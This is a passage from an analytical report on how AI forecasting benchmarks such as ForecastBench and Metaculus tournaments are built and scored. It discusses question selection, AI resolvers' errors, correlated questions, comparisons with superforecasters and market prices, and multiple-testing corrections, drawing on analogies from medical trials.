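The filters affect what the test measures. An agent must be able to find the answer, and the instructions said a person should be able to verify it in about ten minutes. These requirements favour events that leave a clear public record, such as a vote or a drug approval. They would exclude a question about whether a rival's secret weapons programme has advanced, even though a government may care more about the answer.

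Starting from the news also produces many questions about whether a large institution will soon do what it has announced. Bosse and colleagues noticed that these almost always resolved as no, because large institutions are slow. Across the whole set, 70.6% of questions resolved as no, while the five forecasting systems gave average probabilities of yes between 0.37 and 0.42. A model could therefore improve its score on this set just by learning that official plans are often delayed, which is only a small part of forecasting.

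ForecastBench instead uses only a few templates for its dataset questions, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows. Every question based on share prices asks whether a price will be higher on a later date, which is close to a coin toss. The conflict questions ask either whether a type of event, such as riots, will be more common in a country than its recent average, or whether it will be more than ten times as common. The answer to the second kind should rarely be yes. Conflict questions made up 3,220 of the 6,402 questions that *Pitfalls* tabulates, but they are a smaller share of each round because half of every round comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

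Market questions reflect the interests of the people who trade on them. Of the 914 questions from Polymarket, 468 were about sports. Manifold hosts many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym. Testers often remove these by dropping questions with few forecasters, but *Pitfalls* found that this also removes many reasonable questions, especially ones that settle quickly.

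Good and mediocre forecasters score about the same on ForecastBench's many market questions with prices close to 0 or 1. A forecaster who says 0.08 when the true probability is 0.03 loses only 0.0025 on average, while one who says 0.65 when it is 0.5 loses nine times as much. *The copier line* found that the average forecaster's result, relative to the market's, differed by 0.035 between the questions with the most and least certain prices. The mix of questions can therefore affect results as much as a real difference in skill.

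*Pitfalls* gives an example of how the Brier score, where lower is better, favours some skills over others. A test has 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the 5% events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% events, and scores 0.125 overall. Another knows only the base rate for the 5% events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the 50% events, and scores about 0.10 overall. The second ranks higher, although someone who insures against disasters would prefer the first.

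### The dispute over ForecastBench's questions

The sharpest criticism of these questions comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the argument. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argued that dataset questions suit AI because they have long records and clear base rates (the usual frequency of an event). The questions resolved by then were mostly of this type and had short horizons. Developers also know the question templates and can train for them. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters had similar concerns when surveyed about AI progress.

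*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's July reply to newer results, adds that some market questions are really dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company would rather take topics from people who have decisions to make.

The benchmark's organisers partly agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events. It also announces new dataset questions for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of values.

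Bastani and colleagues argue that forecasting is a useful proxy for general intelligence because it requires a model to gather data, reason about causes, think in probabilities and combine information. Bosse and colleagues go further and call forecasting an "ungameable" measure of general intelligence. The evidence fits the weaker claim, since on their questions GPT-5 beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

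However, Bosse and colleagues also use these results to show that their questions are good. The same results can't independently establish both that the questions are good and that a high score on them is evidence of intelligence. A model could also do well on share prices and riot counts through statistical habits that would not help with a new diplomatic crisis. Good Judgment's criticism is stronger against claims about forecasting in general than against using ForecastBench to track progress on the kinds of questions it contains.

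### Volunteers in UK Biobank

Epidemiologists have long argued about samples that differ from the population. UK Biobank, a prospective study of British adults, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 503,317 (5.45%) joined. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) found in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* that the volunteers were healthier than the public. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of the volunteers smoked, compared with 22% in a national survey. At ages 70 to 74, the volunteers' death rates were lower than the national rates by 46.2% for men and 55.5% for women.

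Researchers disagree about whether UK Biobank's volunteers can show how smoking affects the risk of death, though they are not suitable for estimating how many British people smoke or die. Fry and colleagues argue that the volunteers can show such effects. Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* by comparing the volunteers with participants in 18 national studies, which had an average response rate of 68%. In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who had never smoked, compared with 1.99 times in the national studies. Most other links were also similar, although the link between smoking and lung cancer was weaker in UK Biobank.

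Other researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteered, and their conclusion was less reassuring. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* used census records for this. Among the volunteers, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of eligible people in the census. According to a later review, *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, reweighting changed nearly all the associations tested between demographic characteristics and reversed the direction of some. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* also reports distortions in genetic research.

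These findings are compatible. Batty and colleagues tested well-established causes of death, while the reweighted associations were between traits that themselves affect who volunteers. A made-up example shows how a false link can arise. Imagine a population in which education and health are unrelated, with 100,000 people in each of four groups:

| Group | Share who volunteer | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
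| Educated and healthy | 6% | 6,000 |
| Educated and unhealthy | 5% | 5,000 |
| Less educated and healthy | 5% | 5,000 |
| Less educated and unhealthy | 1% | 1,000 |

Among the volunteers, 55% of the educated are healthy, compared with 83% of the less educated. Education seems bad for health only because less educated people in poor health rarely joined.

In an AI test, the average score is like the death rate among volunteers, because it depends on which questions are in the sample. A ranking can be more robust, but only if one system's lead is similar on every type of question. Suppose lower scores are better, and model A scores 0.10 on data series and 0.20 on diplomacy, while model B scores 0.13 and 0.16. B wins if the two types count equally, but A wins if data series make up 80% of the test. Real rankings also vary by question type. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on ForecastBench's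 dataset questions, while GPT-4.5 was the best on its market questions, mainly because it copied market prices.

Organisers can publish scores for each type of question so that readers can weight them to suit their own needs. Reweighting can't make up for questions that are missing altogether, such as those about secret programmes or the distant future.

### How AI agents decide the answer

Bosse and colleagues ran three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt, to resolve each question. The three disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 made the final decision on those. Resolving a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes, so a person would have needed about 325 hours for the whole set.

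The agents had most trouble showing that something had not happened. A lack of news reports is enough to conclude that America did not attack Greenland, but less prominent events may go unreported. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they found no news of it, and the answer was in a database they would have had to search. Agents also struggled with online forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDFs.

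A vote among three copies of the same model can't catch a mistake that all three make. The two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on 100 or more. Changing the prompt therefore exposed more doubtful cases, and changing the model would probably expose even more.

Annulments need particular care. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any question, and all five annulments in the full set came from Opus. In one of the three cases where the expert would have annulled, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. A shutdown like that can void many questions at once, and a forecaster who predicted the disruption gets no credit. If an agent instead resolves the question as no because the figure is missing, forecasters who gave low probabilities score better. Organisers should decide before the round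 what will happen if a source stops publishing.

### Random errors hurt good forecasters most

Wrong resolutions don't affect all forecasters equally, even if they occur at random. Let *d* be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, so that a forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens has *d* = 0.1. If the resolver records the opposite outcome with probability *e*, the expected Brier score is

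(1 − *e*)*d*² + *e*(1 − *d*)² = *d*² + *e*(1 − 2*d*).

With an error rate of 5%, this gives:

| Distance from the truth | Score with correct resolutions | Expected score with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When 5% of the answers are recorded incorrectly, the forecaster who was confident and right gets a worse score, five times as high, while the score of the one who was confident and wrong improves. An error rate of 5% is fairly high. Paleka and colleagues estimated a rate of 1% to 5% when they used an AI search tool to resolve questions, and the expert in the Bosse study found two reversed answers in 100.

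Random errors can also reward a forecaster for being too cautious. If an event has probability *p* and the resolver records the wrong outcome with probability *e*, the resolver records a yes with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. For an event with a 2% chance and an error rate of 5%, this is 6.8%, so a forecaster who says 7% should score better than one who correctly says 2%.

The effect is worse with the logarithmic score, another common measure, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. *Pitfalls* considers a forecaster who knows every true probability, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The forecaster reports each probability unless it falls outside a fixed lower or upper limit, in which case they report the limit. With an error rate *e*, the lower limit that gives the best average score is 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*), and the upper limit is one minus that. For *e* = 0.05,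 the limits are about 9% and 91%, and this forecaster scores better than one who always reports the true probability.

### Errors that favour one system

Errors in resolving questions are worse when they tend to help the same competitor. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. If Gemini misreads a question when forecasting, it may misread it the same way when resolving, and its mistaken forecast would then look right.

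If two forecasts differ by 0.2, reversing the answer changes the difference between their scores by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Reversed answers on 2% of questions, all in Gemini's favour, would therefore give it an advantage of 0.008, about half of its lead over GPT-5. There is no evidence that this happened. Of the two reversed answers that the expert found, one was wrongly yes and the other wrongly no, but two answers are too few to rule out a bias.

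In a medical trial, a doctor who knows that a patient received the new drug may be less inclined to call an unclear episode a heart attack. Many trials therefore send the records to a committee whose members don't know which treatment each patient received, a practice called blinded outcome adjudication. Blinding matters most for outcomes that require judgement and least for death from any cause.

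In a forecasting test, blinding means that the resolver doesn't see the forecasts or know which system would gain from an answer. Human checkers should also reach their own answers before seeing the automated ones. Bosse and colleagues don't say whether their expert did so.

If the model that resolves the questions is also being tested, it can repeat its own mistake without seeing its forecast, so blinding isn't enough. The resolver should come from a developer with no system in the test, or several developers' models should resolve each question and a person should settle the disagreements. People should also check a random sample of the questions on which the models agree, since the models may all have made the same error.

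### Many questions, few independent events

A test with 500 questions may contain much less information than 500 independent questions would, because one event can settle many of them. Of the 1,499 questions from Bosse and colleagues, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. One was whether at least ten hostages would be released alive under an agreement, and another was whether enough aid trucks would enter Gaza in December. A ceasefire would make both more likely. The share-price questions in ForecastBench have the same problem, since a fall in the whole market affects nearly all of them.

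Medical researchers face this in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole villages or clinics to a treatment. People in the same village share doctors, water and infections, so studying another hundred of them adds less than studying a hundred people from elsewhere. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard correction to AI tests. If *n* questions come in clusters of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

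*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

For 500 questions in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the effective sample size is 500/2.8, or about 179. The standard error is 1.67 times as large as it would be for 500 independent questions.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance problems, is an extreme case of correlated questions. It has about 45 questions for each maintenance rule, and a model's results on questions about the same rule had an average correlation of about 0.90. The whole benchmark therefore provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions, too few to distinguish the three leading models.

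Clustering is harder to correct for in forecasts because nobody labels which questions are related. Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare 180 pairs of questions on the same topic, and it rated 70% of them completely different and only 2% quite similar. This shows that the questions aren't repetitive, but their outcomes can still be related. The hostage and truck questions, for example, are different but depend on the same negotiations.

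How confident we can be in the paper's rankings depends on this. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of simulated repetitions, made by resampling the data. On a random 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received forecasts on related smaller questions, and it did better with them in 94.4% of repetitions. If the repetitions treated every question as independent, and the true correction were 2.8, as in the example, these figures would fall to about 92% and 83%, and the second result would be only a promising sign.

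When testers compare two models on the same questions, they need to know how strongly the differences in the models' scores are correlated across questions. This correlation may be lower than the correlation between the outcomes, because the same surprise raises or lowers both models' scores. Testers can estimate it by resampling whole topics instead of single questions, but this works poorly with few topics. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual methods give standard errors that are too small when there are few topics. It also cites evidence from medicine that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation well enough to plan the main trial.

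### Betting on one scenario

Correlated outcomes also let a forecaster win by gambling. *Pitfalls* describes a forecaster in September 2024 who must answer many questions about American policy in 2025. An honest forecaster makes a forecast for each possible president and averages the two. A gambler picks one candidate and answers every question as if that candidate had already won. The gambler has about an even chance of an excellent score, while the honest forecaster can expect only a decent one.

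The paper illustrates this with coins. A hidden toss decides whether all the coins in a set will land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. These are the expected Brier scores for three forecasters who each give one probability of heads for every coin:

| Probability of heads | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
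| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster, who says 1/2, has the best score on average but will almost never win a contest with many coins, because one of the gamblers will do better. The problem comes from giving a prize or headline only to the best result, not from the Brier score, which still rewards honesty on average. The winner of one forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to choosing answers that would maximise the chance of winning.

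*Pitfalls* found no clear evidence that language models gamble in this way, and they may not be consistent enough to do it well. But even if no model gambles deliberately, if many models lean towards different political or economic scenarios, the one ranked first after a given year may simply have leaned towards the scenario that occurred.

Adding more questions about the same months would only make the lucky model's lead look more certain. *Pitfalls* recommends testing systems over several separate periods and changing the dates of the forecasts as well as the questions. If all the forecasts were made before the same election, they would depend on its result in every period. FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, later released a benchmark of 1,417 questions that also cover October to December 2025. Its announcement cites the earlier paper as evidence of how hard these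 questions are, so the two sets probably overlap. A model that guessed correctly about Gaza or the US government shutdown could benefit in both, so good results on the later benchmark would do little to confirm the earlier ones.

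## Comparing models with people, market prices and one another

A Brier score means little by itself, because 0.15 may be good on hard questions and poor on easy ones. Testers therefore compare a model's score with the scores of people, market prices or other models. These comparisons can mislead even when the questions, dates and answers are sound.

### Historical and concurrent controls in medicine

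A clinical trial compares patients who receive a new treatment with a control group of patients who don't. The control group is concurrent if its patients come from the same period as the treated patients, and historical if doctors saw them earlier, usually before the treatment existed.

Historical controls are cheap and let every new patient have the treatment, but things other than the treatment also change over time. Suppose a hospital buys a better scanner in the year it introduces a useless drug. The scanner finds milder cases, so a larger share of patients survive. Comparing them with the previous year's patients would make the drug look effective.

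Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith measured the problem in *Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (1982), using six treatments that researchers had tested both against historical controls and in randomised trials. Of the 56 studies with historical controls, 44 (79%) found the treatment better, compared with 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%), whose controls were concurrent. Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of study, but the historical controls did worse than the randomised ones. Adjusting for known differences between patients changed the results little. Some of the randomised trials may have been too small to detect a real benefit, so historical controls may not explain the whole gap.

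In AI testing, a concurrent comparison group answers the same questions as the model at the same time, while a historical group's results come from an earlier period and usually from other questions. Errors from historical comparisons in medicine mostly favoured the new treatment. In forecasting they could favour either the model or the comparison group, since the newer questions may be easier or harder than the old ones.

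### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

According to *The copier line*, 39 superforecasters answered one round of ForecastBench questions in July 2024. The benchmark compares new models with the median of their forecasts, although it has tested those models on different questions.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

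The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference:

| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tests did not detect a difference. That is not evidence of equality, because a test with too little data will often miss a real gap. To show that a cheaper drug is about as good as the standard one, medical researchers run a non-inferiority trial. They state in advance the largest shortfall they would accept, then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse. The July announcement gives no such limit.

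The institute cautions that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

The announcement also reports that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. This board counts only dataset questions, and a system can join once 225 of them have resolved. The institute expects many of the 17 to stay ahead, but Good Judgment cautions that of four Google DeepMind models above the superforecasters on this board in March 2026, only one was still above them by mid-April.

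### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment objects that AI developers keep improving their systems while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. The difficulty is in applying that measurement of the superforecasters' skill to questions they never answered. Its age is not necessarily a problem, since their skill may have changed little in two years.

The company also argues that the exercise did not show what superforecasters can do. They had many questions and little time, worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment understands that about eight people answered each question on average. Its smallest commercial projects use at least 16 people, who can revise their forecasts. The company also cites randomised experiments in which teams did better than individuals.

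A reader of the 2025 results from Bastani and colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one of its members. Both criticisms are reasonable because they concern different claims. The median of eight people working alone is a demanding standard for one model, but a well-organised team could probably do better.

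The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged the problem of extrapolation and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another exercise of the same kind would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing competition in which people can update their forecasts. The institute appears not to have published results from the new round by early December. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people.

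### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a concurrent comparison of professional forecasters and bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, from January to April, ten professionals and 173 bots answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus gave the professionals three days for each question and let them see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the human forecasts.

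Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of a team of ten bots. It chose the bots by their results on 198 other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

The score for each question is

100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. (Numeric questions use probability densities.) Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

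| Season | Bot team's average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1.0) |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) |

The spring score means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.2% lower than the professionals did, for example 0.494 instead of 0.5. In the second quarter of 2025, the shortfall was 18%. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but on many of the questions where the bots did better, they did so by larger margins.

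The bots would have passed a non-inferiority test if Metaculus had set a margin of five points in advance, but would have failed with a margin of four.

The improvement since 2025 is measured by comparing periods that had different questions and different bots. But each season has its own human group, so a change in the difficulty of the questions can't easily explain the improvement. The design resembles a series of small trials, each with concurrent controls.

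Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The team result was still close because combining forecasts helped the bots. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team. Metaculus treats the individual ranking as weaker evidence, since luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place when there are many contestants.

The gap remained small in the next tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The change since spring was not significant either. Professionals took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the close result depends on choosing good bots.

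In July, Good Judgment argued that professionals had led in all of Metaculus's quarterly competitions "by a large margin". That was roughly true of results up to mid-2025, but not of either 2026 tournament.

People and bots also compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such contests. The Cup shows that bots can compete at the top, but it is a weaker test of the average difference between bots and people, because the top places include only the contestants who did best.

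### What each comparison can support

| | ForecastBench, July 2026 | Metaculus, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When people forecast | July 2024 | Same period as the bots |
| Questions shared with new AI systems | None | 99 |
| How people worked | Largely alone | With discussion |
| How the AI side was chosen | From the top of the leaderboard | By results on other questions |
| How far ahead | A week to ten years | Up to a few months |

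On one set of short-term Metaculus questions in early 2026, a good team of bots did about as well as a team of professionals, and was unlikely to be more than five points worse. These results provide little evidence about forecasts for several years ahead.

ForecastBench is better suited to comparing AI systems that answer the same round of questions and to following progress over years. Its comparison with superforecasters depends on a statistical adjustment between old and new questions. Both tests show that the gap has become small, and because they have different weaknesses, the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

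### Adjusting for difficult questions

Differences between questions can easily hide differences between forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system on 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds and found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. The system scored 73.3 and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 (higher is better), but Grok had entered only the first round, which was harder. On the questions both answered, the gap was 1.4 points instead of 2.8 and was not statistically significant.

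When forecasters have answered different questions, ForecastBench adjusts their scores. For dataset questions, it uses what statisticians call a two-way fixed effects model:

score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + error.

The question effect is larger for questions on which everyone does badly, and the forecaster effect is what remains after allowing for this. The model can compare two forecasters who share no questions if others link them. These made-up Brier scores show how:

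| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| Older model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| New model | | 0.15 |

The new model scored 0.15 on the 2026 questions, 0.05 worse than the superforecasters' 0.10 on the 2024 questions. The older model answered both sets and scored 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions, so the adjustment treats those questions as 0.04 harder. Subtracting 0.04 from the new model's score gives an estimated 0.11 on the 2024 questions, 0.01 worse than the superforecasters.

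This adjustment works only if the older model was equally skilful in both years. If half of its decline came from outdated knowledge, the 2026 questions would be only 0.02 harder, and the new model would be 0.03 behind the superforecasters. Attributing the whole decline to harder questions would therefore make the new model look better than it is. ForecastBench reduces this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

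The method also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on all questions. If the older model is unusually good at predicting share prices, and the 2026 set has more questions about them, the new questions will look easier than they are. The link may pass through several models, and each step adds error. Bastani and colleagues say that confidence in the ranking falls as the overlap between question sets shrinks.

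The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to *The copier line*, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. This is a strong result, but a simulation can test only the problems its designers include.

For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's, so a negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. *The copier line* gives the superforecasters' Brier score as 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, and the market's as 0.1003, which makes their adjusted score −0.0173. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 on other questions. Its lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters could easily be luck, because the confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012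 for the difference if the two results are independent.

Every question here has a market price, so no chain of models is necessary. But the market has to be equally accurate in both periods. If traders have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, beating the market by 0.0173 was easier in 2024 than it is now, and the adjustment understates how well the newer systems forecast.

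Subtracting the market's error in full may also give too much credit to forecasters who got hard questions. *The copier line* estimates that when the market's squared error is 0.03 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.02 higher. The superforecasters' questions were hard in this sense, since the market's average error across all questions was 0.077. However, when the analysis instead grouped questions by how uncertain the price was beforehand, and included only strong forecasters, it found that the superforecasters' mix of questions had raised their error by about 0.0006. This suggests that their lead over the market doesn't come from the mix.

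### Why a published score can fall by itself

In April 2026, Good Judgment pointed out that the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6 because of the scale on which the leaderboard reports results, although their forecasts had not changed.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced this scale, called the Brier Index:

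Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 50. For market questions, the leaderboard first adds the market's average squared error on all resolved questions to the adjusted score. According to *The copier line*, this average rose from about 0.056 in April to 0.077 in August as more questions resolved. The superforecasters' index therefore went from

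100 × (1 − √(0.056 − 0.0173)) ≈ 80.3

to

100 × (1 − √(0.077 − 0.0173)) ≈ 75.6.

Readers should therefore compare index scores only with others from the same day. The adjusted score of −0.0173 doesn't have this problem.

Taking the square root also means that an exaggerated forecast can get a better expected score than an honest one. If we applied the index to a single event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 0.7 would score 58 on average, but a forecast of 1 would score 70. The leaderboard averages many squared errors before taking the root, so exaggeration should gain little there. The Forecasting Research Institute first called the index strictly proper, meaning that only an honest forecast gets the best expected score, but corrected this in March 2026.

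### Copied market prices

Tournament entrants on ForecastBench see a market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Since prices are usually accurate, staying close to them produced a good score but showed little about how well GPT-4.5 could forecast by itself.

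The institute has also run its own models both with and without the price. *The copier line* reports these typical scores on market questions:

| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Model without the price | 51.5 |
| Model with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |

When the models weren't given the market price, their forecasts were little better than always answering 0.5. Giving them the price made their forecasts much better, but still less accurate than the price itself.

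Copying is harder to establish for outside entries, because a good forecaster and a good market should often agree, and entrants don't have to publish their prompts. Nine of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.99 with the market price, but that alone doesn't show how those forecasts were produced. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some referred to them in their explanations.

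A fairer question is whether a forecaster adds any information beyond the market price. Medical researchers ask a similar question when they give every patient the standard treatment and add a new drug for only half of them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, applied this idea to 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. It predicted the outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the model's forecast together, and measured the improvement.

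AI models raised the average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened) by about 0.001, which corresponds to a 0.1% increase in that probability. Their gain showed no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters raised the average log-likelihood by about 0.09, which corresponds to a 9% increase.

The result for models is based on a large amount of data, but mostly from ForecastBench's standard runs. Outside systems with research tools did slightly better, though the paper calls this signal fragile. The finding is therefore better evidence about ordinary models given a price than about specialised systems such as Cassi's. The human figure comes from one round with only 23 superforecasters. Vaticinus Research also develops its own forecasting systems.

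The same paper shows that subtracting the market's score doesn't reveal which entries copy the market price. If all entries cover the same questions, the subtraction changes every average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. An entry that closely copies the price can still rank above one that makes an independent but less accurate forecast.

Murphy used a baseline that makes copying easier to see. It took the market price for market questions and the historical base rate for dataset questions, without using a language model, and scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. Cassi's system and Grok were not significantly better than the baseline on the questions they had answered, while Murphy's own system was better by 3.4 points. However, although the questions were the same, Murphy ran that system as a backtest, with newer models and date-filtered search, while the other two had forecast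 before the outcomes were known.

### How many entries look superior by luck

The longer a leaderboard is, the more likely it is that some model on it scored well by chance. Good Judgment quotes a survey respondent who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

Suppose 200 systems are exactly as accurate as the market, and the test for each wrongly declares an equal system better 2.5% of the time. We should expect 200 × 0.025 = 5 of them to look significantly better than the market. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false winner is

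1 − 0.975²⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

Real systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors are related. The expected number of false winners is still five, but they are more likely to appear together or not at all.

*The copier line*, an independent analysis posted on an online forum in August 2026 under the name Dominus, applied this reasoning to ForecastBench. It covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better.

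The correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings, here to 5%. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/527, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Before the correction, two forecasters had significantly beaten the market, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). To be the only one still significant after the correction, an entry would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001.

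Two entries appeared to beat the market, which is about as many as chance would produce. On the uncorrected test, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, leaving 90 that might be equal to it. If all 90 were equal to it, about 2.25 should look better by chance, and the probability of two or more doing so would be 66% if their errors were independent.

*The copier line* argues that we can still take the two uncorrected results seriously because other people had named both forecasters weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard on largely the same data. The system's result would remain significant after a simple correction for up to 12 tests, but the institute was choosing from far more than 12 entries. Testing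 the system on new questions would be fairer.

The analysis describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but it tested them against the newer price from the due date. An entry that exactly copied the older price would therefore tend to score worse. When compared with an estimated score for the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were still level or worse. That is a large majority, but it was not tested for significance. The 527 entries may also include some of the institute's own runs that were not shown a price.

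The corrected count is higher than the uncorrected one, which would be impossible if both used the same test. The corrected count was probably based on one-sided p-values and the uncorrected count on two-sided intervals. The analysis also resampled questions one at a time, so its intervals may be too narrow where one event settled several questions. Most entries probably still did worse than the market, but exactly how many is uncertain.

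Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if the comparison group was lucky or unlucky. ForecastBench compares every AI system with the same superforecaster forecasts from July 2024. If those forecasters had an unlucky round, every system looks better. The 17 submissions above them on the preliminary leaderboard are therefore not 17 independent findings. Using a new human group in each round would keep one unlucky set of forecasts from affecting every later comparison.
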